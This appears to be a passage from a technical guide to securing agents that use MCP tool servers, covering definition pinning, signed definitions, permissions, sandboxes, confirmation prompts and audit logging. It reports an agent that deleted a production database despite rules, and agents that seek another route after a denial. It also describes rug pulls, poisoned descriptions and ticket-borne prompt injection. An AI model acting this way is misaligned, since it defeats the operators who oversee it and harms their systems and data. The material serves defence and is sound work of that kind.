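A client receives the complete definition of every tool, so it can detect changes by comparing each definition with the one the user approved. Pinning means storing a fingerprint of the approved definition and refusing or flagging any definition that doesn't match. Programmers use lock files similarly, to keep a program on the same versions of its packages. Any difference from the approved definition, harmful or not, counts as drift.

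The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a text. Nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same value. The usual method, SHA-256, produces 64 hexadecimal digits, however long the text is.

### How a client pins a tool

1. The client puts the definition in a standard form, for example by sorting its fields alphabetically and removing optional spaces. Without this step, a server that sent the same fields in a different order would seem to have changed the tool.
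2. The client computes the hash of the result.
3. When the user approves the tool, the client stores the hash and a copy of the definition with the approval.
4. Each time the client fetches a tool list, it hashes every definition again and compares the results with the stored hashes before the model receives anything.
5. If a hash differs, the client holds the tool back. It can block the tool, or show the user what changed and ask for approval again.

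The client needs the copy from step 3 because a hash reveals that something has changed but not what.

A tool without a stored hash is unapproved, even if it comes from a server the user has connected. In the operator's case, `share_audit` would have no hash on day 30. Her client has to keep the tool's whole definition from the model until she approves it, because the description could redirect her other tools as soon as the model read it, even if the client blocked calls to `share_audit` itself.

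### A change the user doesn't see

Suppose `audit_page` also accepts a token that lets it open pages that aren't public yet. The operator approved this definition on day 1:

```json
{
  "name": "audit_page",
  "description": "Check a web page for errors.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "url": { "type": "string" },
      "page_token": { "type": "string" }
    }
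  }
}
```

On day 30, the server sends the same definition with one addition to the token's entry:

```json
"page_token": { "type": "string", "x-mcp-header": "Token" }
```

The new field makes the client copy the token into an HTTP header, where proxies and load balancers that handle the request can read it. The example is adapted from *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal project by the developer jkelly-dev1. The project is built on version 2026-07-28 of the protocol, which introduced this field. The specification warns server developers not to use the field for sensitive values, but the operator doesn't get that warning. If her client's approval prompt shows only the tool's name and description, the two versions of the tool look identical to her.

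A hash of the name, or of the name and description, is the same for both versions. A hash of all the fields the protocol declares for a tool is different, because they include the changed input schema. A hash of the whole object as received is also different, and it would change even if the only difference were an added field that the protocol doesn't define.

### Which fields to include

To compare these four choices, jkelly-dev1 made eight harmful changes and three harmless ones to a set of five tools. The table shows how many each choice flagged, with and without a further step that cleans up the text by collapsing spaces and deleting invisible characters:

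| What the client hashes | Harmful changes detected (of 8) | False alarms (of 3) | Detected with text clean-up | False alarms with text clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Name and description | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All declared fields | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Whole object | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

For the whole object, sorting the fields and resolving references within the schema reduced the false alarms from three to one without losing a detection. Text clean-up removed the last false alarm, which came from a description with different spacing, but it also hid an attack. In that attack, invisible characters make a description appear on screen in a different order from the one the model reads. A client that deletes these characters before hashing would miss the change, and the text on the approval screen could mislead the user. It is safer to hash the text as it arrived and accept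 an occasional prompt about spacing.

The fingerprint missed the eighth change whichever fields it covered, because the tool's input schema referred to a document at an outside address, and someone edited that document without changing the definition. A client can refuse to pin a definition that contains such a reference, or fetch the document and hash it as well.

The project's developer selected these eleven changes, so the rates don't predict what share of real attacks each choice would catch. The ranking is more reliable, since a hash can't detect a change in a field it doesn't cover.

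Several existing designs hash only part of the tool object. Microsoft's draft specification *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) calls for separate hashes of the description and schema. mcpseal, a program that runs between a client and its tool servers, hashes the name, description and input schema. Without text clean-up, either design should catch four of the eight harmful changes, but would miss a changed annotation or display title. If the operator's client trusts the dashboard server's annotations, someone could mark `edit_alert_rule` as read-only, and her client would stop asking her before the tool changed a threshold. ai-tool-guard's *MCP* module hashes only the name and schema, so it would miss a rewritten description, the change in Microsoft's invoice scenario.

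A client can also drop fields before hashing. The official Python SDK discards fields it doesn't recognize when it reads a tool list. This is harmless if the model receives only the remaining fields. But if the client hashes the reduced version and passes the original to the model, the hash will match even though the model reads text that nobody approved.

### Whether the hidden fields affect the model

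In another test, jkelly-dev1 tried Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on five tool changes that a hash of the name and description would miss. For each change, each model did the same task six times with the original tool and six times with the changed one, making 120 calls in all. Most of the changes had no measurable effect on either model. Neither a misleading display title nor an instruction in an undeclared field led them to choose the wrong tool.

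When the changed schema included a parameter for an outside address, Opus 5 refused the task all six times, while GPT-5.6 Terra called the tool all six times. Terra left the address parameter out, so this wasn't theft, but it did send a ticket number that the approved schema hadn't provided for. A company that relied on Opus 5's refusals would lose that protection if it switched models, whereas a hash comparison works the same way with any model.

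Six trials can't rule out an effect. A model that fell for a change 39% of the time would still resist it six times in a row in about one test out of 20:

0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05

The effect is small partly because Anthropic's programming interface accepts only a name, a description and an input schema for each tool. Titles and annotations reach the model only if the client copies them into the description. Changes to titles and annotations therefore mainly endanger the user, who sees a false title or no confirmation prompt. The header in the `audit_page` example exposes the token without changing what she sees or how the model behaves.

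### Keeping the approval record out of the agent's reach

The stored hash has to be tied to a particular server. A server reports its own name, and the protocol doesn't verify it. When jkelly-dev1 stored approvals under that name, a second server that copied the name and the definition was approved too. Storing them under the launch command from the client's configuration prevented this. For a remote server, the web address can be used instead.

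The agent must not be able to edit the record. A team that uses mcpseal saves the hashes in a lock file among the project's other files. DataStax, a database company, keeps a similar file for one of its projects, and that project's automatic build fails if a definition no longer matches. Storing the hashes with the project lets colleagues who review it see every change to an approval. But a coding agent often has write access to the same files. If instructions in a malicious ticket led it to replace the stored hash with that of a poisoned definition, the next comparison would succeed. The agent might also be able to remove the comparison program from the client's configuration.

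Both the record and the checking program therefore belong somewhere the agent's account can't write, such as a company server or a separate account on the same machine. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design document for a product that controls access to tool servers, describes a central store where an administrator approves each new hash. It rejects automatically approving hashes when a tool first appears as a security risk.

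How quickly a client detects a change depends on how often it fetches the list. In a simulation, jkelly-dev1 had a client make 12 calls, 30 seconds apart, to a server that changed its definition after approval:

| When the client fetches the list | Calls made before it detected the change | Lists fetched |
|---|---|---|
| When the server's five-minute freshness time runs out | 9 | 2 |
| After 60 seconds at most | 1 | 6 |
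| Before every call | 0 | 12 |

The server's owner sets the freshness time, so an attacker can choose how long the change goes unnoticed, although the Python SDK limits this to 24 hours. The delay is less dangerous than it may seem because the model still had the approved description during the nine calls, so a poisoned one couldn't influence it. The server's code could already have changed, but a fresh list might not have revealed that.

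Pinning for a short period also leaves gaps. *Tool Definition Pinning* describes an adapter that guards against changes during a session. If a client records a new baseline at the start of each session, it will accept any change made between sessions.

### Ordinary updates look like attacks

Most drift comes from routine updates by developers. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* gives an example in which a developer updates a package from version 1.4.2 to 1.5.0, and three reworded descriptions each set off an alarm. A hash can't distinguish an improved explanation from a planted instruction. Microsoft's draft nevertheless classifies every mismatch as a critical rug-pull finding, so it would report all three rewordings as attacks.

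Some server developers want the opposite. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026) sorts a server's changes by how much they disrupt a running agent. If new tools or parameters appear but old calls still work, the model mentions them at a natural pause. If old calls would fail, the model stops and asks the user to reconnect. For another class of changes, the model updates itself without the user knowing. This is convenient when the server is honest, but it would fail as a security measure because a change that leaves old calls working can still contain a harmful instruction.

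People who are asked to renew approval too often can get into the habit of accepting requests without reading them. MCP Hangar's design lets each organisation choose whether to log a mismatch, issue a warning or block the tool. Only blocking prevents the agent from using the changed tool, but an organisation might start with warnings to find out how often its servers change.

Showing the user what changed also helps. The client in jkelly-dev1's project sets a changed tool aside and names the field that changed, so the user doesn't have to reread the whole definition. But the operator would still need to know what `x-mcp-header` does to make a sensible decision about `page_token`. In a company, someone who understands tool definitions should probably decide whether to approve these changes.

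Overwriting the stored fingerprint can also prevent later warnings. Microsoft's draft requires the scanner to update the stored fingerprint's version number when it finds a mismatch. If a developer interpreted this as replacing the approved hash too, the scanner would warn once and then treat the new definition as approved, even if no one had read the warning.

### What a definition check cannot detect

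Even a hash of the whole definition would have caught only some of the attacks on tools and agents in the earlier examples:

| Case | Would pinning have detected it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs' addition tool | No | The description was already harmful when the user approved it |
| The rewritten description in Microsoft's invoice scenario | Yes | The text changed |
| A poisoned `share_audit` on day 30 | Yes | The new tool has no stored hash |
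| The hidden recipient in postmark-mcp | No | Only the code changed |
| The changed launch command in Cursor | No | The command runs before the client receives any definitions |
| The Jira ticket with hidden instructions | No | The instructions were in a tool's result |

Pinning proves that a tool definition is unchanged but never that it is safe, as jkelly-dev1 points out. If the operator approves a poisoned definition, her client will block any later correction until she approves that too. Someone still has to examine the full text before the first approval.

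Code on the user's own machine needs a separate pin. Chi's *Pin your MCP server versions* recommends specifying the exact package version in the server's launch command. If the server comes as a Docker image, which bundles a program with the files it needs, the command can include the image's hash. The hash is stronger because it covers everything in the bundle, while a package with a fixed version may still load newer versions of the packages it relies on. Neither method makes the chosen version safe or works for the page-audit server, whose code runs on another company's machines.

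*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) describes a rug pull that passes every check before use because the tool waits until people trust it before changing its behaviour. The paper assigns the second line of defence to the application that runs the agent, where the change can become visible. It also maps 13 defence products against 49 kinds of attack, including MCP-Scan, a product with tool pinning. The mapping is based on what each product is designed to handle, so it gives no detection rate for pinning or any other defence.

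### Signed definitions

A pin can show whether a tool's definition has changed since it was approved, but not who wrote it. To address this, Bhatt and colleagues propose the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which adds digital signatures to tool definitions. A publisher signs the definition with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that it was signed with that private key and hasn't changed since.

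Under ETDI, approval works as follows:

1. The publisher writes a definition that includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs, and signs all of it.
2. The client obtains the publisher's public key from a source it trusts, such as a registry of keys, and checks the signature. If the check fails, it rejects the tool.
3. The client compares the version and hash with those the user last approved. It asks the user again if the version is new, or if the content has changed under the same version number.
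4. If the user agrees, the client stores the new version, hash and permissions.

The permissions can be OAuth scopes. OAuth is the standard behind many login screens that let one program use an account in another, and a scope is a named right, such as reading tickets. In this form of ETDI, an identity provider, the service that handles logins, issues a token for a particular tool, version and set of scopes. If the page-audit company wanted a new version of `audit_page` to read the operator's tickets, it would have to declare the extra scope, and her client would ask her about it. The identity provider can also revoke the token if someone discovers that the tool is harmful.

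A valid signature proves that whoever controls the private key signed this exact definition. If the client knows which key a company uses, an impostor who copies that company's tool can't sign it as the company. But a valid signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest. A dishonest publisher can add a harmful instruction, raise the version number and sign the result, and a thief with a stolen key can do the same. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a stolen key. In either case, the client would find the signature valid and ask the user about the new version, so she would be protected only if she noticed the harmful change. If the client accepted signed updates automatically to spare her the prompts, she would lose even that protection.

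ETDI also allows the publisher to include a hash of the server's API contract, the formal description of the requests its underlying service accepts. A change to the contract would then require a new version and a new approval. But this doesn't check the code, because the publisher supplies the hash and a remote client can't verify that the running program follows the contract. A program can also do something extra without changing its contract, such as keeping a copy of every address it receives.

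Old versions are another weak point. The paper's sample procedure lets each client allow, warn about or block a version older than the approved one. If a client allows it, an attacker could bring back a properly signed version with a known flaw.

The evidence for ETDI is sample code showing that it can be built and an argument about how it would stop each attack. Bhatt and colleagues don't measure how many attacks it detects, how much delay it adds or how users respond to the extra prompts. They expect publishers to struggle with managing keys and note that the scheme needs broad support from both clients and tool publishers.

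The choice of fields matters for signatures as much as for pins. In a specification from Assay, a project that records evidence about agents' tool calls, the signature covers the whole tool definition except the signature itself, so changing an annotation would invalidate it. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) also proposes signatures that cover the full tool object. That proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that is not a standard and expires after six months unless its author renews it.

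### Whether the protocol should require pinning

Specification Enhancement Proposal SEP-1766 is a formal proposal to change MCP. According to MCP Hangar, it would require servers to publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool and was still open on 1 May 2026. The Model Context Protocol index of proposals didn't list it as accepted or final in late November 2026. It is probably about a year old, since proposals with similar numbers date from October and November 2025.

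That doesn't mean the maintainers have rejected it. Under the Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal needs the backing of a working group or the core maintainers before formal review, and a working prototype before acceptance. A proposal with no sponsor after 180 days becomes dormant, but its supporters can revive it by finding one.

A hash published by the server would add little protection by itself. A malicious server could change a description and keep publishing the old hash, and a client that compared only the published values would find no difference. The client has to compute the hash from the definition it receives, which it can already do without a protocol change. A published hash would be more useful for comparing installations, such as when a company's security team wants to check that all employees have the definition it reviewed.

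In practice, users mostly get pinning by adding a separate product. mcpseal blocks changed tools once installed. MCP Hangar began building its version without waiting for a decision on SEP-1766. Zuplo, which sells a gateway (a service that sits between agents and tool servers), considers automatic pinning the right direction but says its own product doesn't yet do it. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most clients don't ask for approval again when a tool's description changes. Some may have improved since then, but it is unclear whether any major client now pins full definitions by default.

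There are good reasons to leave the check to clients. Kanellopoulos, in *Tool Metadata Poisoning*, quotes the November 2025 specification's admission that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The client also holds the record of what the user approved and controls the prompts the user sees. Different users may want different rules. In their March post on annotations, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describe developers of autonomous agents who regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead, while companies ask for more information about each tool. The maintainers also look for guarantees outside a server's annotations, and they suggest trying new metadata in a tool's `_meta` field, which needs no change to the specification.

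The client is clearly the right place to compare fingerprints, but these arguments are weaker as a case for leaving fingerprinting out of the specification. If developers choose different standard forms and different sets of fields, two clients will compute different hashes for the same tool, and a security team can't publish one list of approved hashes for both. Users may also assume that a client with pinning covers the whole definition when it covers only the name and schema. The specification could define a common form and recommend renewed approval after any change, while letting each client decide whether to warn or block.

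## Which permissions and confirmations limit the damage?

A tool server can do only what its credentials, its machine and its network connection allow, whatever its tool definitions claim. The operator and her company can restrict all of these without knowing whether a definition is honest. Each restriction contains some failures and not others:

| Control | A failure it contains | A failure it doesn't contain |
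|---|---|---|
| Narrow service-account permissions | A ticket tells the agent to change an alert rule, but the account can only read | The agent reveals sales figures that the account may read |
| Read-only mode in the tool server | The agent misunderstands a question and tries to overwrite a dashboard | A thief takes the server's token and contacts the monitoring system directly |
| Short-lived tokens | A thief finds last week's token in a log | The agent misuses a token that is still valid |
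| Separate credentials for each server | An intruder on the page-audit server finds no key to the ticket queue | The agent copies data from one server to another |
| Sandbox for a local server | A backdoored package searches the user's files for private keys | The package misuses the email account it needs for its work, as postmark-mcp did |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Planted code tries to send cloud keys to an unknown address | The agent writes the keys into a ticket on a permitted service |

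Different programs enforce account permissions and read-only modes. The monitoring system checks what the service account may do, so this limit holds even if the tool server's code is malicious. The tool server enforces its own read-only mode, so a flaw or backdoor in that server can defeat the mode. Using both makes sense.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026) cites a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in one call, despite written rules against destructive operations. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete backups, the company could have restored the data.

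### Grafana's permissions and read-only mode

Grafana's *MCP tools reference* lists `datasources:query` for one data source as the only permission needed by the tool that queries Prometheus, a database of measurements. If the operator's dashboard server were built on Grafana, `query_metrics` would probably need only that permission.

Changing alert rules also requires `alert.rules:write`, which an administrator can limit to one folder of rules. Grafana's server uses a single tool, `alerting_manage_rules`, to list, read, create, change and delete rules, so a user who approves this tool by name to read a rule also approves deletions. Grafana still rejects those deletions if the service account has only `alert.rules:read`.

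Other permissions are less precise. The tools for Grafana's incident records rely on Grafana's basic roles, so an account that only has to open incidents needs the Editor role, which also grants other write access.

The `--disable-write` option puts the server in read-only mode. The agent can still query data and read dashboards, but it can't change dashboards, alert rules, incidents, annotations or snapshots. It also loses two diagnostic tools, one that looks for error patterns in logs and one that finds slow requests, because both save their results as an investigation.

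Grafana Labs' documentation lists the writes this option disables. The list doesn't mention proxied tools, which reach the agent through Grafana from other tool servers and are on by default. An administrator who wants a strictly read-only server should check what those tools can do or turn them off with `--disable-proxied`.

Few people choose this kind of protection when it is optional. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol reported in March 2026 that about 17% of users enable the read-only mode of GitHub's tool server. Some of the others need write access, but a company that wants most agents to use read-only mode should probably set it centrally.

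### Atlassian's permission groups

According to Atlassian's *Authentication and authorization*, the company's tool server normally acts with the rights of the person who connects it. This stops an agent from exceeding that person's access, but operators often have broad access.

Atlassian also lets an organisation's administrator allow or block reading, writing and searching, everywhere or for individual apps. Changes take effect immediately. By default, allowing writing also allows any write permissions that Atlassian adds later, without another review, but administrators can switch this off.

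These groups are too broad for some purposes. In Atlassian's *Supported tools*, the group `write_jira` includes creating tickets, editing them, changing their status and commenting, so an administrator can't use it to let an agent create tickets but not comment on them. Permanent deletion is in a separate group, which is off by default.

The `write_jsm` group, for Jira Service Management, includes a tool that can close an operations alert and another that can approve or decline a pending request. If the operator's agent has access to this group, it may be able to approve requests that she is supposed to review herself.

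Atlassian's server also complicates approval by tool name. To save space in the model's input, it lists only its main tools at first. The agent searches for the rest and runs them through three general tools: `executeRead`, `executeWrite` and `executeDestructive`. A permanent approval saved for `executeWrite` could cover every write tool the agent finds this way. Pinning the initial list wouldn't pin the definitions of the tools found by search. A security team could instead pin the complete list that Atlassian offers for gateways that need one.

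### Tokens, sandboxes and network limits

A token's rights matter as much as its lifetime, because a thief may need only a minute to misuse it. The Model Context Protocol security guidance recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes and requesting more when the agent first attempts a privileged action. But when a client requests an extra scope, it should also request the ones it had before, so an agent that needed write access once may keep it. A short token lifetime limits this only if the next token leaves out the extra scope.

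Setup instructions can encourage people to grant too much access. Microsoft's guide for its SRE Agent, which does operations work, lists token scopes that include write and administrator rights in Bitbucket, Atlassian's code-hosting service. But according to the same guide, Atlassian did not yet list any Bitbucket tools as supported.

A company can also restrict where a token works. If the company has a list of permitted IP addresses, Atlassian applies that list to its tool server however the user logs in. Someone who steals a token then also needs access to the company's network.

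For servers on the user's own machine, the protocol's guidance recommends a sandbox with minimal access to files and the network. The user can then grant individual folders or connections as needed. This would have limited the harm from Cursor's changed launch commands, because the attacker's program would have started inside the sandbox.

Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes them as safe but notes that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. A server that queries a remote monitoring system needs network access, so its sandbox must allow connections to that system.

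An egress proxy, a machine that all outgoing requests must pass through, can limit that exception to named destinations. It could have stopped the Grafana server's requests to a cloud metadata service, but not the theft through Jira, where the agent contacted only Atlassian.

### Splitting the operator's agent

The operator's present agent reads customers' tickets, holds internal figures and can change things, all in one conversation. Her company could separate these abilities:

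1. **Reading.** One agent has `query_metrics` and `read_ticket`. Its servers use accounts that can only read, and its client doesn't load links or images from its answers, since a web request can carry data out.
2. **Proposing.** When the agent thinks something should change, it fills in a form with the action, the target, the new value and a reason. The form has no effect on any live system.
3. **Checking.** An ordinary program, with no language model in it, accepts only a few actions, such as filing an internal ticket or changing the threshold of a listed alert. It looks up the current value and shows the operator the proposed change.
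4. **Carrying out.** If she approves, the program makes exactly that change with a separate account. No agent has access to this account.

A second agent uses the page-audit server. This agent has no access to tickets or metrics and can audit only public pages on a fixed list. The operator gives it the address herself.

Most of the earlier attacks then lose a part they need:

| Earlier attack | After the redesign |
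|---|---|
| A customer's ticket makes the agent post sales figures in a comment | Removed, because the reading agent can't post |
| The description of `audit_page` plants a false rule about comments | Removed, because the reading agent never receives that description |
| `share_audit` publishes the audit of an internal page | Removed, because the audit agent can reach only public pages |
| A ticket persuades the agent to raise an alert threshold | Reduced to a proposal, which the operator may still approve |
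| A stranger calls the exposed dashboard server | Reduced to reading, because its account can't change anything |
| New code in the dashboard server returns false figures | Not removed |

The first three protections don't depend on how well the model resists an attack. Even if the model tries to follow malicious instructions in a ticket, it cannot post a comment. The weak point is now the operator's decision on each proposal, because a planted ticket can still influence the agent's diagnosis and the reason it gives.

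Two of Atlassian's tools differ in whether the agent can apply a change itself. One returns a link that opens Jira's workflow editor with the change filled in, and a person has to apply it. The other returns a plan for changing a screen and applies the change only if the caller sets a commit option. The model can set that option, so the second tool helps prevent accidental changes, but stopping a misled agent also requires a confirmation prompt in the client or a permission limit.

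Her company has to create and maintain more accounts, and someone has to write the checking program and extend it for every new kind of change. The operator must copy addresses to the audit agent and bring back the results. If an alert goes off at three in the morning, any fix has to wait until someone is awake to approve it. This may be too much for a small team, but the team could get much of the benefit by giving its current agent read-only accounts and making changes by hand.

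### What a confirmation prompt should show

The operator can judge a proposed change only if the confirmation prompt describes the change itself. "Allow the dashboard server to run `edit_alert_rule`?" isn't enough. Suppose a ticket has persuaded the reading agent to propose a higher threshold. A useful prompt would include:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Target | Alert "Checkout errors", production web shop |
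| Change | Threshold from 2% to 20% of checkouts |
| Effect | Last night's errors peaked at 9%, so the new rule would have sent no alert |
| Outside text | The agent read a ticket from a customer before proposing this |
| Undo | She can restore 2%, but not alerts missed in the meantime |

The effect and the outside source would make her stop. The checking program should take these facts from the monitoring system and its own records, because the agent's explanation may repeat what the attacker wrote. Anthropic made a similar choice for its automatic reviewer, which doesn't see the agent's own messages, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The program must also ask for approval again if the rule or the proposed value changes between the approval and the action.

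Many prompts lack this information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them, including 31 in which the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but lets the script do anything. In 80 reports, the user had switched to automatic approval.

Prompts could also show whether an action is reversible. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners regarded writes and deletions as risky, but also considered the possible consequences and whether they could recover. It also found that agents look for another way to proceed after a user denies a request. Denying a request is therefore reliable only if the agent's accounts don't have permission to proceed another way.

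The choices offered in an approval prompt also matter. Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program that lets users approve a tool for a particular folder, recipient or type of effect instead of approving the whole tool. They replayed 50 real sessions from six developers and identified 291 calls that went beyond what the user had authorized earlier, such as deleting a folder in a different project. ConLeash flagged 278 of these calls, whereas a permanent approval for the tool would have let all 291 through without a prompt.

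The program's developers produced those results and also decided which calls went beyond an authorization. Not every such call was harmful. ConLeash assumes that tool servers aren't malicious. Still, the replay shows that little can be inferred about later calls from a permanent approval.

### How carefully people read prompts

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, which users are right to approve, so neither figure proves that users are careless.

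Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is the most direct evidence that attention falls with repetition, but it has limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an operator with a live shop. Those who saw more than 50 prompts may also have differed from those with short sessions. Anthropic published the results to support its own product's switch to auto mode, in which a model reviews most actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

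Smaller studies have similar findings. Of the 16 people in Li and colleagues' user study, only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than from growing trust.

Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond the assigned task.

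| How participants gave permission | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| They approved every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model approved some actions and passed on the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| They set rules in advance for four types of action | 39.6% | 10.9 |

Participants in the last group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan compared only whole designs, so we can't tell from the study why this group approved more. After setting rules, participants may have felt that they had already made the important decision.

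Yan worked alone and without a formal ethics review, and the participants had nothing real at stake. Recruitment for the last group continued after random assignment had ended. After correction for multiple comparisons, that group still differed reliably from the first group but no longer from the second.

People who had to review every action in Yan's study blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. The tests are too different to compare directly, but Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language about familiar things such as money and private messages. In Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about quality rather than safety, but people still seem more willing to object when they can see what an agent is trying to do.

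### Whether sandboxes can replace prompts

These findings support the argument that agents should ask less and work inside stronger limits. A sandbox applies the same rules to every call. Frequent prompts can weaken security by leading people to turn them off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. If an agent works on a copy of the code, with no access to secrets or the network, a person has little to approve until the work is finished.

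The operator's agent, however, works on the live shop. A sandbox can allow or block its connection to the monitoring system, but it can't check whether a permitted change is safe, because safe and harmful changes can use the same tool, account and destination. For example, raising a threshold from 2% to 3% may be sensible, while raising it to 20% hides an attack.

Fixed limits on arguments can cover part of this gap. The checking program could refuse any checkout threshold above 5%, so neither a ticket nor a tired operator could raise it to 20%. ConLeash lets users write such limits in ordinary language, and in the study it correctly enforced 45 of 48. The failures came from vague rules such as "don't touch my photos". But a limit protects only against dangers someone has foreseen, and a threshold of 4%, which the program would allow, might be just as harmful on a quiet night.

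An automatic reviewer can consider context that a fixed limit ignores. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, a mistake the user usually wouldn't make herself.

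The evaluation company Trajectory Labs later tested auto mode against indirect prompt injection. It tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each on Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even without any permission checks, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so the test shows little about how much protection the reviewer adds.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This fits its case for fewer prompts, because an operator who doesn't have to approve every query has more attention for the changes. Under the redesign, when she asks about last night's errors, the agent would query metrics and search tickets without asking for approval, and she would decide only whether to file the new ticket.

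## What should monitoring watch for, and what should follow an alert?

The operator sees her question and the agent's answer but little of what the agent did in between, even if she confirms each change. Her company needs a record of those steps and a way to notice the few entries that matter.

### What to record for each action

Suppose the agent posts a public comment on ticket 4812. Anyone who later wants to explain that comment needs eight facts, and no single program has all of them:

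| Fact | Example | Where to record it |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | "Do last night's checkout errors need a ticket?" | Client |
| Agent identity | The operator's agent, with the client version and the model | Client |
| Server identity | The ticket server's address and version | Client or gateway |
| Definition fingerprint | The hash of the `add_comment` definition that the model received | Client |
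| Arguments | Ticket 4812, visible to customers, full text of the comment | Client, gateway or tool server |
| Approval decision | Saved approval from the first week, no prompt shown | Client |
| Result | "Comment posted" | Client, gateway or tool server |
| Change in the target system | A new public comment on ticket 4812 | Ticket system |

The result and the actual change need separate entries because they can differ, as they did with postmark-mcp.

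Comparing the logs can also expose actions that didn't come from an agent. Every change by the ticket server's service account should match a call in the server's log, and every call should match a request in some client's log. A change without a call suggests that someone is using the account's token directly. A call without a client record suggests that a stranger has reached the server, as Pillar Security's researchers were able to do with Grafana Labs' tool server.

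Existing designs cover only part of the list. In the gateway specification Microsoft drafted, each audit entry has the time, agent, tool, arguments, decision, reason and approval status, but not the user's request, the server, the fingerprint or the result. The gateway keeps separate records of its scans, which an investigator would have to match to the audit entries by agent, tool and time. TruLens' *MCP Instrumentation*, the guide to a program that traces AI applications, lists the server's name and the tool's description and input schema among the data captured with each call. An investigator could use these to check whether the description or schema had changed.

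Logs can easily omit the user's request. OpenTelemetry is an open standard with software libraries for collecting logs, measurements and traces. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for such data, notes that OpenTelemetry's library for OpenAI calls records prompts and answers only if the developer switches this on. Developers have good reason to hesitate, because the recorded text may include customers' details. The operator's company could keep the full text for a few weeks, letting only a few investigators read it, and keep the rest of the record for longer.

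Tool arguments can contain secrets, and a log that stores them in full creates another copy that an attacker could steal. It is safer to replace a detected key with a note of its type and the argument it was in. An investigator then knows which key to revoke without being able to use it.

### Why an API log may not show who or what acted

The ticket system's own log, often called an API log, lists each request the system received and the account that sent it. Its entry for the comment might contain only the time, the action and the name of the ticket server's service account. If colleagues' agents share that account, the entry doesn't show whose agent posted the comment.

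Giving each person a separate account solves only part of the problem. If the ticket server used the operator's own account, her name would appear in the log whether she typed the comment herself, asked her agent to post it, or asked about something else and a customer's ticket misled the agent into posting it. An investigator with only the API log could blame an employee for an outsider's attack.

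The tool server can authenticate each caller and log the caller's identity with a reference number. If the ticket system has a suitable field, the server can attach the same number to the change. An investigator can then trace the comment to the call and then to the client's record of the conversation. That record is essential because the ticket server's logs don't show what the model read from the other two servers.

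### What version 2026-07-28 offers

These records are easier to connect if every program uses the same identifier. Version 2026-07-28 of the protocol documents how to do this with trace context, an existing web standard. The client puts a `traceparent` value in the request's `_meta` field, with one identifier for the whole chain of steps and another for the step that sent the request. If each program passes on the chain's identifier, the ticket system's log can contain the same identifier as the client's record of the operator's question.

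Some developers already did this. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal, the maintainers documented the key names so that developers wouldn't choose different ones and break the connection between logs. However, the protocol doesn't collect the traces. *Server Context*, part of the official Ruby SDK's documentation, says that the SDK passes the values through but developers have to connect them to a tracing system. Langfuse, which makes tracing software, warns that clients and servers produce separate traces by default.

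The server has to check credentials to identify who sent a request. The sender chooses the trace identifier, as well as the name and version that a client should include with each request, so none of these proves who sent it.

The removal of sessions also means that a company can no longer group logged requests by the protocol's session identifier. Without trace context, it has to group them by caller and time. One action can also appear twice in the logs, because the client resends a call with a new request number if a tool server asks for input partway through. The client also has to do this after a broken connection, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. Two identical `create_ticket` entries could therefore mean one ticket or two, and the company can only find out which by checking the ticket system's record.

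### Tool names in HTTP headers

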